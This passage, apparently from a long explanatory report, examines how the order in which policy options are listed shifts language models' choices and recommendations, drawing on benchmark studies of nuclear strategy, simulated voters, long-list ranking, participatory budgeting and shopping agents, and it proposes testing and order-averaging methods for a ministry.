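| Qwen3-32B | 31.1% / 31.2% | 24.1% / 18.7% | 26.3% / 23.4% |
| Ministral 3-14B | 21.4% / 22.0% | 22.1% / 25.9% | 23.9% / 30.2% |

Two to six of a person's 20 choices typically changed after the swap. Chance probably explains very little of this. In a side test with a smaller Qwen model at the same temperature, only 0.55% of answers changed when the researchers repeated an identical request.

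The choice of proposals adds more uncertainty than chance does. Qwen's 31.2% in Chile has a margin of error of half a percentage point if the 90 proposals stay fixed, but the plausible range widens to between 25% and 37% if other proposals could have been used. The wider range applies to a ministry, because its own list would be a new set of proposals.

In France and Brazil, Gemma and Qwen leaned towards the top proposal and Ministral towards the bottom one. When the French prompt included the person's political position, Ministral picked the top proposal 48.2% of the time, but 22.1% of its choices flipped when the order was reversed, so it picked the top proposal both times in about 9% of pairs and the bottom one both times in about 13%. Without the political position, nearly all its flips went to the bottom proposal. Adding that one line about the person changed the direction of the flips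 much more than their number.

Someone using a model to simulate public opinion might not mind individual flips if they cancel out over thousands of answers. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia partly tested whether they do. For each proposal, they measured how much more the right favoured it than the left did, among real people and among the model's simulated ones, and correlated the two. In Chile, swapping the order changed 31% of Qwen's choices but barely moved its correlation, from −0.44 to −0.47. The negative values mean that Qwen got the country's left-right divide backwards in both orders.

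After the swap, the correlation fell from 0.49 to 0.23 in France and from 0.41 to 0.04 in Brazil. These falls exaggerate the effect of order, because the original order in both countries put the person's real choice first, which inflates the correlation for any model that favours the first option.

### How one clarification added to the flips

The prompt gave a person's political position as a bare number, such as 4 out of 5, without saying which end was the left. The researchers later ran Qwen again with the ends labelled "extreme left" and "extreme right", keeping the proposals and their order the same. The flip rate fell from 31.1% to 25.5% in Chile but rose from 24.1% to 37.5% in France and from 26.3% to 43.1% in Brazil.

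In almost all the extra flips, Qwen chose whichever proposal was listed first. In the published figures, the share of pairs for which it picked the top proposal in both orders rose from about a fifth in France and Brazil to about 34% in France and 39% in Brazil with the clearer scale. The share for which it picked the bottom proposal both times stayed at 5% or less. Nobody has explained why describing the voter more clearly would strengthen the preference for the first proposal, or for the letter A.

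The researchers picked the model and the new wording after seeing their earlier results, so 43.1% is an example of how high the rate can go, not an estimate of the usual rate. Still, a ministry that tests its prompt for order effects and then improves the wording has to run the test again, because the old result may no longer hold.

### From playing a citizen to giving advice

These models were predicting what a stranger would choose, not giving their own advice. Even a statistical model trained on the Chileans' other choices predicted their last two correctly only 69% of the time, and the language models were right between 53% and 61% of the time. The language models had only a person's age, sex and perhaps a number, so they may have had little basis for choosing between the proposals, and order has the most influence over such near-ties. An official who asks for a model's own judgement,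 and lets it reason first, might find that order changes its choice less often.

Other features of the test suggest the opposite. More than nine in ten of the Chilean pairs contained proposals from different policy areas, whereas a licence and strict liability are rival answers to the same problem. Rival answers may well be harder to tell apart.

Officials also tend to ask several questions in one conversation. In a separate run, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia gave the small Qwen3-8B its earlier choices for the same person. This changed 18% of its choices compared with asking each question separately, and its agreement with the real person fell from 53% to 49%. The order of the questions in a conversation may therefore matter as well as the order of the options.

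### Advice on nuclear strategy

The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark of Jensen and colleagues comes closer to the ministry's situation. Its prompt casts the model as an adviser and asks for a recommended action with reasons. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios in four areas:

- escalation in a crisis, with five options from taking no action to a nuclear strike
- arms control, where a state either cooperates with an agreement or does not
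- non-proliferation, with three levels of intervention against another state's nuclear programme
- proliferation, where a state either seeks nuclear weapons or does not

With real countries filled in, the scenarios became 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times at a temperature of 1, which produced about 380,000 answers. Every run listed the options in a new random order, but the top option was always labelled A and the letters ran in sequence from there. An apparent preference for a position could therefore again be a preference for its letter.

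In the escalation scenarios, models chose the option in each of the five positions between 16.5% and 22.7% of the time, compared with the 20% expected if order made no difference. In proliferation, every model's choices were split almost exactly evenly between positions, and in non-proliferation no position received more than 38.7% of choices, compared with an expected third. The imbalance was larger in arms control, where Llama 4 Maverick picked the second option 65.3% of the time, and Qwen3-235B and GPT-5.2 each picked it more than 60% of the time.

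Jensen and colleagues conclude that the uneven shares are "not a major cause for concern". That is defensible for their purpose of comparing models, because random ordering puts cooperation first about as often as second, so a bias towards the second option does not favour cooperation overall. The bias can still hide differences between models, because a model that always picked the second option would appear evenly split on every treaty.

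A government that asks only once sees the options in only one order, which makes the second-place shares in arms control worrying. If the second place wins a share $s$ of the answers, moving an option from first to second place raises its chance of being recommended by $2s-1$ on average, by the same arithmetic that gives the lower bound on the flip rate. For Llama, that is 31 percentage points. Llama recommended cooperation in about 52% of its answers overall, which works out to roughly 37% when cooperation came first and 68% when it came second. The average size of the shift could be larger, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out in the 31-point figure.

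The same calculation for all eight models gives very different results:

| Model | Prompts with five identical answers | Answers that pick the second option | Average shift, in points | Second-option share where answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49% | 65.3% | 31 | about 80% |
| Qwen3-235B | 63% | 63.3% | 27 | about 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63% | 61.8% | 24 | about 80% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 48% | 59.4% | 19 | about 70% |
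| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 54.7% | 9 | about 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 57% | 52.5% | 5 | about 55% |
| GLM-4.7 | 77% | 51.0% | 2 | about 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86% | 49.9% | 0 | about 50% |

The last two columns are calculated from the published figures. The final one assumes that where all five answers agreed, the chosen option was listed second about half the time, as expected from random ordering. Any excess of second-option choices must then come from the prompts on which the answers differed. If those differences were pure chance, the figure would be 50%. For Llama, Qwen and GPT-5.2 it is 80% or more, so a fairly consistent tendency to choose the second option accounts for much of their apparent indecision about treaties.

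The contrast between arms control and proliferation fits what experiments on near-ties have found. Every model advised against seeking nuclear weapons in about 99% of answers or more, so order could change almost nothing. In arms control, GLM and Gemini had the clearest overall preferences, each rejecting cooperation about 70% of the time, and neither showed much position bias. Claude and DeepSeek fit the pattern less well, because they split almost evenly over arms control as a whole but also had little position bias. An even split across many scenarios can come from firm preferences that differ from one scenario to the next.

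Jensen and colleagues also tested versions of the escalation scenarios with added sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike. The additions changed how often a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike by at most 8 points. Swapping two lines in a treaty question had a larger effect on some models, although the two areas are not strictly comparable.

### Why five random orders mix order with chance

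Advice on escalation often varied between runs, despite the near-even shares. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24% of them, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. For DeepSeek, this figure was 42%.

The design does not separate the effect of option order from the model's randomness, because both can change the answer between runs. Five options have 120 possible orders, so five runs use five different orders about 92% of the time. At a temperature of 1, the answer can also vary when nothing else does.

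Three invented models show how much this can hide. Each answers a set of treaty questions five times, with the two options in random order:

| How the model chooses | Prompts with five identical answers | Answers that pick the second option |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 6% | 50% |
| Always picks the second option | 6% | 100% |
| Always picks the first option in half of the scenarios and the second in the rest | 6% | 50% |

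Choosing at random produces the same results as the last model, even though option order determines every one of that model's answers and has no effect on random choices. Telling the two apart would require asking the same question repeatedly with the options in a fixed order.

Models' answers to political questions can vary very little by chance. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports how well repeated answers agreed on survey questions, US Supreme Court cases and votes on bills in Congress when the answer order stayed the same. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, Claude Haiku scored 1.0 on every set, and Claude Sonnet and a small open model scored 0.97 or higher. If answers to the nuclear scenarios were as consistent, order would account for most of the disagreement. But voting for or against a bill is a simpler choice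 than picking one of five responses to an attack, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The published data may already allow a better answer, because Jensen and colleagues released the order of the options along with the answers. With two options, about half of all pairs of runs share an order by chance. Those pairs can serve as the baseline of repeats, so someone could isolate the order effect without sending new prompts. In escalation, only one pair of runs in 120 shares an order, but that still leaves about 490 matching pairs per model, enough for a rough estimate.

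### When neither option fits

The large order effect in arms control may come partly from poorly chosen options. Jensen and colleagues reran one prompt from each of a random tenth of the scenarios, adding "None of the above" and room for the model to describe what it would do instead. Models chose "None of the above" in 12 of 64 escalation answers and in 28 of 72 answers in the other areas. In arms control they did so in 14 of 24, and all 14 proposed cooperating under conditions.

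A model that favours conditional cooperation has no good answer when it must choose between joining a treaty and staying out. Both options are partly right, so a slight preference for one position in the list could decide its answer. This would explain why models rejected the options most often in arms control, and why position effects were strongest there. This explanation is a guess, because the 24 answers come from only three prompts. It is also uncertain because "None of the above" always came last, without a letter, and most of the models already leaned towards the last option in arms control.

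Two of the researchers then independently matched the 40 alternatives to the original options. For 28 alternatives, at least one researcher chose the option that the same model had recommended most often in the main test, and for 20 of these, both did. Jensen and colleagues take this as support for their lists, and it does suggest that the forced answers were often the nearest available. But agreement with a model's most common answer is weak evidence of stability when the model gave that answer in three of five runs.

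For the ministry, a switch between the licence and voluntary standards could likewise mean that the model would, if offered the option, choose a licence for the largest developers and voluntary standards for everyone else. The ministry could check this quickly by adding that option to the list or by asking an open question first.

### Contested debates and foreign policy

*Are LLMs ready for HARDCHOICES?* (Nikolaev, 2026) tests models on policy debates that divide people who otherwise share the same politics, such as those over sex work and nuclear power. Germany and New Zealand regulate sex work, while Sweden criminalizes buying it. Germany has abandoned nuclear power, but France has not. Each side is normal policy somewhere, so neither answer is plainly wrong. The model answers on a five-point scale between two positions, with indifference in the middle. The positions have no natural order,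 so the test also swaps which comes first.

A scale can reveal shifts that a flip rate misses. Suppose 1 means full support for the position printed first and 5 full support for the one printed second. If a model answers $x$ in one order and $y$ in the other, consistent answers add up to 6, and

$$\frac{x+y-6}{2}$$

measures its pull towards the second position. A model that answers 4 both times has changed sides, with a pull of 1. A model that answers 5 and then 2 still favours the same policy, but less strongly, and has a pull of 0.5. An official who asked it for a yes or a no would notice nothing.

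Nikolaev found that models were often incoherent on these questions and surprisingly rarely neutral. This counts somewhat against the theory that order effects mostly reflect indifference, because the models could give a neutral answer and rarely did. It also contrasts with the tests by Mahajan and colleagues, in which models often declined to rank abstract values. Perhaps models are more likely to express no preference about privacy and truthfulness than about nuclear power. However, incoherence includes more than order sensitivity, so it can't be converted into a flip rate.

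When models favored one side, they agreed very closely with one another. So some of their positions on contested policies probably reflect real, shared preferences, which a change of order would be less likely to overturn.

In *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) measure models' diplomatic preferences. It is uncertain whether they varied the order of the options. The nuclear benchmark, by several of the same researchers, lists repeated runs in random order among its additions to earlier work. This suggests, but does not prove, that the foreign-policy benchmark lacked them. If the order was fixed, a measured preference for the more forceful option, for example, could partly reflect its place in the list.

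### When the current policy comes first

Policy papers often list the current policy first, as the baseline for the other options. If a model recommends the current policy, the reason may be its position at the top of the list or a tendency to favour the status quo.

The second tendency can be strong. The University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) describes a test of 11 models with more than 7,500 queries about vehicles, recipes, home heating and climate policy. Asked whether to go ahead with a plan, the models said yes to 70% of plans already in place and 34% of new ones. A bias towards answering "no" would probably lower both figures, so it does not readily explain the gap. Some of the gap may be reasonable, since changing course has drawbacks and an existing plan has at least proved workable. Seth Wynes, one of the researchers, notes that favouring the status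 quo might be useful for proven medical advice but is a problem for the climate, where change is necessary.

To separate the two tendencies, a tester has to vary both the order and which policy is in force. Suppose the ministry asks about the licence and strict liability, and the model picks the licence at these invented rates:

| | Licence listed first | Licence listed second |
|---|---|---|
| Licence is the current policy, liability is new | 80% | 60% |
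| Liability is the current policy, licence is new | 50% | 30% |

Being the current policy adds 30 points to the licence's share, and being first adds 20. Averaged over the four cells, the model picks the licence 55% of the time, a slight preference on its merits. But if every briefing puts the current policy first, the ministry sees only the 80% and 30% results. It would conclude that the model has a 50-point bias towards existing policy, when 20 of those points come from the order of the options.

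If the model instead favoured whichever option came second, listing the current policy first would hide part of its preference for the status quo. The ministry might then think the model was impartial, and be surprised when it argued for the current policy in a briefing that listed that policy last.

A ministry cannot honestly tell the model that a new policy is already in force, but it can present the choice as hypothetical or leave out which policy is current. It can always change the order of the options. In the nuclear benchmark, "no escalation" appeared at a random place in the list, so its position does not explain why models chose it in 32% to 58% of their answers. A general preference for inaction, like the one PsyPost reports in moral advice, might explain it.

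### Choices about governing AI

None of these studies tested a model on choices between measures for regulating AI or strategies for making it safe. They therefore provide no flip rate for the ministry's four measures, and their results apply to those measures only by analogy.

Arms control is probably the closest match to an international agreement on AI. In one of the nuclear scenarios, a state must decide whether to join a treaty that bans nuclear tests. Campaigners cite the harm to health and wildlife, while officials warn that the treaty would slow technical progress and perhaps give rivals an advantage. A proposal to limit the training of large AI models would raise many of the same trade-offs. On questions of this type, changing an option's position shifted its chances by an average of about 0 to 31 points, depending on the model. A government that consulted Llama 4 Maverick would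 have faced a much stronger consistent bias toward one position than one that consulted Gemini 3.1 Pro, which showed little. These results may not hold for newer versions of the models.

For domestic measures such as a licence or strict liability, the proposals from Chile, France and Brazil are a closer match in subject, but the models tested on them were smaller, could not reason before answering and were answering in the role of someone else. Their flip rates of 12% to 31% are reason to think the problem could be common, but they don't predict the rate for a large chatbot writing a considered recommendation.

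Order would matter less for AI policy than it did for treaties if training has given a model firm views on how governments should regulate AI. If training has instead taught it to avoid taking sides on the subject, a model that is forced to choose could pick based on the order of the list. Either is possible, and the answer could vary by model.

A direct test would take only 200 questions, with a hundred pairs of AI measures from separate problems each shown in both orders at a temperature of zero. If order truly changed the choice in 25% of pairs, the measured rate would usually fall within about 8 percentage points of that. Repeating every question once, to measure how often the choice changes by chance, would bring the total to 400. Leaving out the letter labels would also rule out a pull towards "A", which neither of the two large studies could rule out.

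## Long lists, full rankings and open recommendations

A ministry that runs a public consultation may have to sort 160 proposals instead of four. A tester can try every order of four measures with 24 prompts, but 24 projects have more than 10²³ possible orders, so the tester can only sample them. Even putting each project in every position once takes 24 prompts. The task also gets harder for the model, which has to compare far more candidates before picking one.

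### How choices drift to the top of a long list

Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Overwhelmed by Choice*, gave models numbered lists of candidates and asked for the only correct one. The models had to find either the passage relevant to a question or the diagnosis that fitted a patient. Accuracy fell as the lists grew. On 1,000 passage questions, Llama 3.1 8B dropped from 95.3% with five candidates to 62.2% with 160, and Qwen3-30B dropped from 99.3% to 91.2%. The much stronger GPT-5.4 scored 98.5% on diagnoses with five candidates, 77.5% with 160 and 49.0% with 640.

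The correct candidates were spread evenly over the list, so a perfect model would take about 20% of its answers from each fifth. With 160 diagnoses to choose from, three open models did this instead:

| Model | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 13% | 4% | 1% | 1% |
| Phi-4-mini | 69% | 14% | 6% | 6% | 3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 46% | 19% | 14% | 14% | 9% |

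The correct diagnosis was in the first fifth of the list for only about 20% of the questions, so at least 61% of Llama's answers must have been wrong diagnoses from that part of the list.

To test whether the models preferred small numbers rather than early positions, Lin and colleagues reversed the candidates' numbering so that the earliest had the largest numbers. The choices still shifted towards the top as the list grew, which points to position bias rather than label bias. Longer prompts don't explain the loss of accuracy either. Adding up to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text while keeping the number of candidates fixed changed accuracy by at most 8.5 percentage points.

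In another experiment, researchers first found the wrong candidate that a model scored highest when the correct one was missing, then inserted the correct candidate at different points in the list. The later it came, the less often it displaced the wrong one, although stronger models sometimes did slightly better when it came at the very end. Attention doesn't explain this pattern, because Phi-4-mini gave more attention to later candidates and still chose early ones.

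The models' scores for the correct candidate also fell as the list grew, while their scores for the wrong ones stayed fairly stable. In Llama and Phi-4-mini, the best wrong candidate eventually outscored the correct one on average. If an early position acts like a small bonus, that bonus would decide more choices as the gap between candidates shrinks.

Unlike these tasks, a consultation has no correct answer. The drift could be worse there because many proposals may be about equally good, whereas most of the wrong diagnoses were plainly wrong. It could also be milder in the best current models. The results broken down by position cover only small open models, and Li and colleagues found that extended reasoning almost eliminated position bias in DeepSeek-V3.2, though on lists of 20 documents at most. In a small Llama model, step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy on long lists but did little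 to reduce the drift.

Splitting the list into small groups helps. Lin and colleagues had Llama pick a winner from each group, then pick among the winners in the same way until one was left. With 160 passages to choose from, this raised accuracy from 57.5% to 71.0% and took 42 questions, which works out to groups of five. However, a candidate eliminated early cannot return. If the licence and strict liability land in the same group, the ministry loses one of them in the first round even if they are the two best proposals.

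The researchers also shuffled the whole list several times and had the model choose among the winners. They report 76.5% accuracy for this method, with about six questions per list. When they repeated it on the same task and model with five different sets of shuffles, accuracy averaged 54.4%, which is lower than asking once. The two figures are hard to reconcile, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

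### Projects competing for a city's budget

In participatory budgeting, residents vote on how to spend part of a city's money. The ballots are long and have no right answers, so they are closer to a policy consultation. In two Swiss experiments, models voted on such ballots, but those models are now old.

*LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024) tested how GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 70B voted on 24 projects proposed for Zurich, such as night buses, bird houses and a music studio. Each model cast 180 ballots, with five projects per ballot, and the researchers ranked the projects by total votes. The budget was 60,000 francs and each project cost 5,000 or 10,000, so only 6 to 12 could win. The researchers repeated the vote with the list reversed, then with the list in its original order but the projects' ID numbers reversed.

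Reversing the list changed the order of about 60% of project pairs in Llama 2's ranking (Kendall's tau = −0.2), close to the 50% expected between two unrelated rankings. Chance variation between ballots probably doesn't explain this, because changing the temperature from 1 to 0.5 or 1.5 left tau above 0.8. GPT-4 Turbo's ranking changed less when the list was reversed, but reversing the ID numbers raised some of its lowest-ranked projects. Position seems to have mattered more for Llama 2, and the ID number more for GPT-4 Turbo.

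Individual ballots came with convincing reasons in every version, and the researchers saw the change only when they added up the votes.

Yang and colleagues report no primacy effect because a project's rank did not correlate significantly with its ID number. That test is too weak to settle the question. With 24 projects, a correlation has to exceed about 0.40 to be significant, and Llama 2's was 0.33 when the list was reversed. A preference for both ends of the list over the middle would produce no correlation. The projects were also grouped by district, so a model that ranked western projects highly would appear to favor the end of the list. Order clearly changed Llama 2's result, but which positions benefited is unknown. The researchers did not vary the order for the human voters, so there is no human figure for comparison.

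The second experiment found much less order bias. Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024), in *Generative AI voting*, had models vote on behalf of real residents of Aarau, based on the residents' survey answers about themselves and the kinds of project they supported. The researchers sorted the ballot's 33 projects by ID number and by cost, in both directions, and also tried the original order, which was mostly the order in which people had registered their ideas. In most cases the selections did not change.

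The exception was Llama 3 8B, which chose about two more projects per ballot in the original order. The order of a long list can change how many options a model approves, as well as which ones, and a choice between two policies can't reveal this effect. If a ministry asks for "all the proposals worth a closer look", the length of the shortlist may depend on the order of the proposals.

It is unclear why Aarau looks so much more stable than Zurich. The Aarau prompts described each voter's preferences in detail, which may have reduced the effect of option order, and the temperature never went above 0.4. The studies also measured different things. Majumdar and colleagues report the effect of order only on individual ballots, where small changes can add up to a large change in the collective ranking if they favour the same projects. They give no flip rate, so "most cases" could mean a wide range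 of rates.

Although their ballots were stable, the models reproduced only about 6% of the voters' own preferences between pairs of projects on the 33-project ballot. Apart from any effect of order, their preferences also changed with the ballot format. When asked for a single favourite, then for approvals or points, most models expressed preferences that agreed across formats 71% to 76% of the time, compared with 97% for people.

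### Ranking every option

A full ranking shows more of a model's preferences than a single choice does, but it can be inconsistent in more ways, only some of which involve the order in which the options were listed.

In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) asked five models to advise the US president in a fictional crisis over Taiwan. In one test, the models ranked 19 actions from most to least reasonable. The list ran roughly from mildest to most extreme, starting with a high-level visit to Taiwan and ending with a full nuclear attack, so a model that merely copied its order would have looked sensible. Reversing the list would reveal the copying, because the model would then rank a full nuclear attack as the most reasonable action.

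The researchers reversed the list for GPT-4o mini only, and found that its rankings varied less from one repeat to the next. This shows that order can affect how much a ranking varies by chance, but not whether it changed which actions GPT-4o mini preferred. A model could give the same ranking every time for the original list and the exact opposite every time for the reversed list, and still score perfectly for repeatability on both. The researchers have released their data, so someone may be able to compare the rankings from the two orders without running new prompts.

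Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024), in *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking*, separated several kinds of inconsistency. They had five models rank the four possible answers to 1,140 exam questions at a temperature of zero:

| Test | What changed | Result across the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Compare two answers, then swap them | Order of the list | The winner changed in 17% to 33% of pairs |
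| Check whether choices between pairs form a chain | Nothing | Scores of 89% to 97%, against 59% for random choices |
| Remove a wrong answer | Set of options | The ranking of the other three was 65% to 81% similar |
| Rank from worst to best instead of best to worst | Order of the reply | The full ranking matched in 28% to 45% of cases |

Only the first row is a reordering test. In that row, GPT-4o had the highest flip rate, 33%, though it was also the most accurate of the five models. Near-ties may explain this, because three of the six pairs on each question contain two wrong answers, and a model that can identify the right answer may have no basis for ranking the wrong ones. If all of GPT-4o's flips fell in those pairs, it would have flipped on about two thirds of them.

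The second row is a check for cycles, such as preferring the licence to liability, liability to incident reporting, and incident reporting to the licence. A model can score well on it and still have a severe position bias. The researchers ran the check separately on comparisons that showed the answer earlier in the list first and on those that showed the later one first. A model that always picked the first answer shown would have no cycles in either set, because its choices would follow the list's order or its reverse.

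The third row may also partly reflect option order, because removing an answer moves every later one up a place. If the ministry drops incident reporting from its list and the model then prefers liability to the licence, the ministry should test the full original list in a different order before concluding that removing incident reporting caused the change.

The fourth row concerns the wording of the request. An official who asks which measures to adopt first may get a different ranking from one who asks which to abandon first, even with an identical list. The two rankings would match by chance about 4% of the time. All the models matched far more often than that, but less than half the time.

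Zhao and colleagues also replaced the letters A to D with Arabic or Roman numerals. The rankings stayed about 90% similar, and they conclude that labels have little influence. But the first label was always at the top of the list, so a bias towards "A" could have been replaced by an undetected bias towards "1".

### When the model finds its own options

In all these tests, the model received the whole list in its prompt. An *AI agent*, a model that can take actions such as searching and opening pages, may read only part of a list before recommending something. The best evidence on this comes from shopping tasks, which also have no single right answer.

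*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that a product's position on the page had a large effect on what agents bought, and that the effect differed between models. Changing the interface did not easily remove it. Choices also shifted when a provider upgraded its model, so test results for one version may not apply to the next.

Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, studied 7,000 shopping sessions with five models and measured separately which listings the agents opened and which they chose. The agents opened more listings than people do. They were less likely to open listings further down, though this effect was smaller than in people, and they were least likely to open those in the middle. Position affected which listing they chose mainly when they used less reasoning effort. More effort also reduced the disadvantage of the middle listings in every model that showed one.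 Two people using the same model with different effort settings could therefore face quite different amounts of position bias.

An agent that searches 160 consultation responses could likewise leave many of the middle ones unopened, and its recommendation might not mention this. The ministry should have the agent log which responses it opened, then repeat the search with the responses in another order. Agents may not treat policy documents as they treat products, because products have prices and ratings that are easy to compare, while an agent may have to read ten pages to understand a proposal for strict liability.

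### How order can reach free text

When the ministry describes its four measures and asks what it should do, their order can affect which measure the reply discusses first, how much space each one gets, and which one it recommends. A model might discuss the measures in the order it received them but recommend the licence every time. That would matter less than a change of recommendation, although an official who reads only the first page would get a different impression depending on the order.

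If a reply starts with a long paragraph on the benefits of voluntary standards, that paragraph can influence the recommendation that follows. A model can avoid this by recommending first and explaining afterwards, but it may then lose the benefit of reasoning before deciding.

Forced-choice results are a poor guide to order effects in open replies. For example, gpt-5-mini's bias changed direction between the two formats. An open question also lets the model avoid choosing between nearly tied options by combining them or adding conditions, as models often did when the nuclear benchmark allowed "None of the above". The order might then affect only the details of the recommendation, such as whether it includes voluntary standards.

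Open recommendations also vary a great deal when the prompt stays the same. In their main experiment, Shrivastava and colleagues asked for open advice on the Taiwan crisis 20 times per prompt, at a temperature of 1. One reply from GPT-4 recommended withdrawing a damaged destroyer for repairs and held off on sending more troops. Another recommended $200 million for automated defences on the fleet and authorised the crews to use non-lethal force. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning also changed the advice, even at a temperature of zero. For most models, this changed the advice about as much as raising the temperature to 0.2 did.

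The researchers measured these differences with a score based on how closely the words of two replies match in meaning. Identical texts score 0 and unrelated ones about 1. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average of 0.08, reordering clauses and sentences gave 0.17, and changing the whole meaning while keeping the structure gave 0.37. They treated scores of 0.25 or higher as a difference in meaning.

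The ministry can't use such a score to determine whether the recommendation changed. Two replies from GPT-3.5 Turbo both advised calming the crisis through talks while protecting naval personnel, yet they scored 0.39, higher than the average for texts whose meaning had changed completely. The researchers also tried to group the replies by meaning, but almost every reply ended up in its own group. The ministry needs a measure that ignores differences in wording but detects when the recommendation changes from the licence to voluntary standards.

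None of these studies tested whether changing the order of listed policies changes which one a model endorses when it answers freely. It is therefore still unclear whether open advice is more or less sensitive to order than a forced choice. The ministry can test this for its own prompt.

### Scoring open advice on the four measures

The ministry could write four versions of its question, so that each measure appears once in each position, and collect ten replies to each version, each in a new conversation. It should list the measures without letters or numbers and tell the model that the order is arbitrary.

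The person who scores the 40 replies must not know which version of the prompt each one answers. Even with the prompt removed, the scorer could work this out from a reply that refers to "your first option" or goes through the measures in the order of the list. Someone else should therefore copy out only the passages that state what the ministry should do, replace any reference to a position with the name of the measure, and shuffle the 40 extracts.

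The scorer then gives each measure one of five codes: adopt, adopt with conditions, postpone, reject or not mentioned. The scorer also records which measure should be kept, according to the reply, if the ministry could adopt only one, or writes "none" if this is unclear. This is the main measure. The ministry has to set the coding rules in advance, such as whether a licence for only the largest developers counts as "adopt with conditions". The amount of space a measure gets should not affect its code, because most of a reply can be about why the licence is a bad idea.

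A second scorer should code the same extracts independently, and low agreement would mean that the rules are too vague. If the scorers are AI models, the order of the measures in their instructions should also vary, because a scorer with a position bias could create the effect being measured.

Meanwhile, someone else can use the full replies to record which measure each one discusses first and how many words it spends on each. Once the scoring is finished, the ministry matches the replies to their versions. Suppose it finds this (the numbers are invented):

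| Place in the question | Replies that discuss it first | Average share of words | Replies that make it the main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 26 | 34% | 13 |
| Second | 6 | 24% | 9 |
| Third | 4 | 21% | 8 |
| Last | 4 | 21% | 10 |

If order made no difference, each position in the list would get about 10 of the 40 replies. The order of the question strongly influences which measure the reply discusses first, and the first measure also gets more space. The endorsements are close enough to 10 each that chance could explain the differences, so there is no clear sign that the model favours any position when it recommends a measure.

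The order could still change the recommendation without favouring any place. To check, the ministry can compare the packages of measures that the replies tell it to adopt. Yang and colleagues compared ballots with the *Jaccard index*, which works here too. For two packages $A$ and $B$ it is

$$J=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|},$$

the number of measures that appear in both, divided by the number that appear in at least one. If one reply recommends reporting and the licence, and another recommends reporting and voluntary standards, they share one measure out of three, so the index is 0.33. (Two replies that recommend nothing can count as a perfect match.)

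Forty replies form 180 pairs from the same version and 600 from different versions. Suppose the average index is 0.72 within versions and 0.58 between them. Replies to the same version differ only by chance, so the gap of 0.14 is the additional difference due to order. A randomisation test on the version labels shows whether a gap that large could arise by chance.

If it could not, the order is changing the package even though the table shows no favoured position. The model might, for instance, add voluntary standards whenever they come straight after incident reporting, because the two then read like a pair. The codes for each measure would show this, since the package would include voluntary standards far more often in some versions than in others.

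## Averaging answers over different orders

A ministry that asks the same question with the options in several orders may get several different recommendations. *Order averaging* combines them into one by using a balanced set of orders and averaging the answers by content. If every measure is at the top of the list equally often, a pull towards the top should help them all equally. How well this works depends on which orders the ministry uses, what it averages, and whether the pull is the same for every measure.

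### Two policies in two orders

Suppose a model chooses policy X with probability $p$ and policy Y otherwise. The *log-odds* of X are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is zero for an even chance and positive if the model leans towards X. In the simplest model of position bias, the preference for X contributes an amount $d$, and first place adds an amount $b$ to whichever policy holds it:

$$\ell_{\text{X first}}=d+b,\qquad \ell_{\text{X second}}=d-b.$$

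The average of the two is $d$, and half their difference is $b$. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) use the same calculation in *BayesJudge* to separate preference from position bias. They note that a single order isn't enough, because it reveals only the sum of preference and bias. The calculation still works in their model if "equal" is an allowed answer, because the tie term cancels out of the ratio between X and Y.

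If $d$ is 0.5 and $b$ is 1.5, the log-odds of X are 2.0 when it comes first and −1.0 when it comes second, so the model picks it 88% and 27% of the time. Averaging the log-odds gives 0.5, or 62%, which is the share X would get without position bias, while averaging the probabilities gives only 57%.

Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, prove that this happens in general. Under the simple model, averaged probabilities always favour the right policy, but any position bias shrinks the margin. If $u=\tanh(d/2)$ and $t=\tanh(b/2)$, then

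$$p_{\text{average}}-\tfrac12=\left(p_{\text{unbiased}}-\tfrac12\right)\frac{1-t^2}{1-u^2t^2}.$$

In the example the fraction is 0.61, which cuts the margin from 12 points to 7.5. The ministry then needs about 110 answers, half in each order, to detect the preference (an average two standard errors above 50%), compared with about 60 if the model had no position bias.

The shrinkage can also make a strong preference look weaker than a mild one. A pair with a $d$ of 1 and a $b$ of 3 averages 55%, while a pair with a $d$ of 0.5 and no position bias averages 62%. A ministry that compares averages across pairs or models should therefore work with log-odds if it can.

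Some developers let users see the probability of each possible token, which gives the log-odds directly. These probabilities are little help with a model that reasons before it answers, because the reasoning has usually settled the choice by the time the model names it. For such a model, the ministry has to estimate the log-odds from the shares in repeated runs. A share of 0% or 100% has infinite log-odds, so a common fix is to add half an answer to each side's count before calculating.

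A $b$ of 1.5 is large but realistic. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had 15 models compare answers to factual questions in both orders and estimated $b$ for each model. It was 1.42 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which means that model would pick the first of two equally good answers 81% of the time. It was 0.95 for GPT-5.1, almost zero for DeepSeek-V4-pro and −2.40 for the older DeepSeek-chat, which strongly favoured the second answer. Some of these estimates come from only one to three sets of answers.

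### When first place helps one policy more than the other

Now suppose that first place adds $b_X$ to policy X but a different amount, $b_Y$, to policy Y. The two log-odds become $d+b_X$ and $d-b_Y$, and their average is

$$d+\frac{b_X-b_Y}{2}.$$

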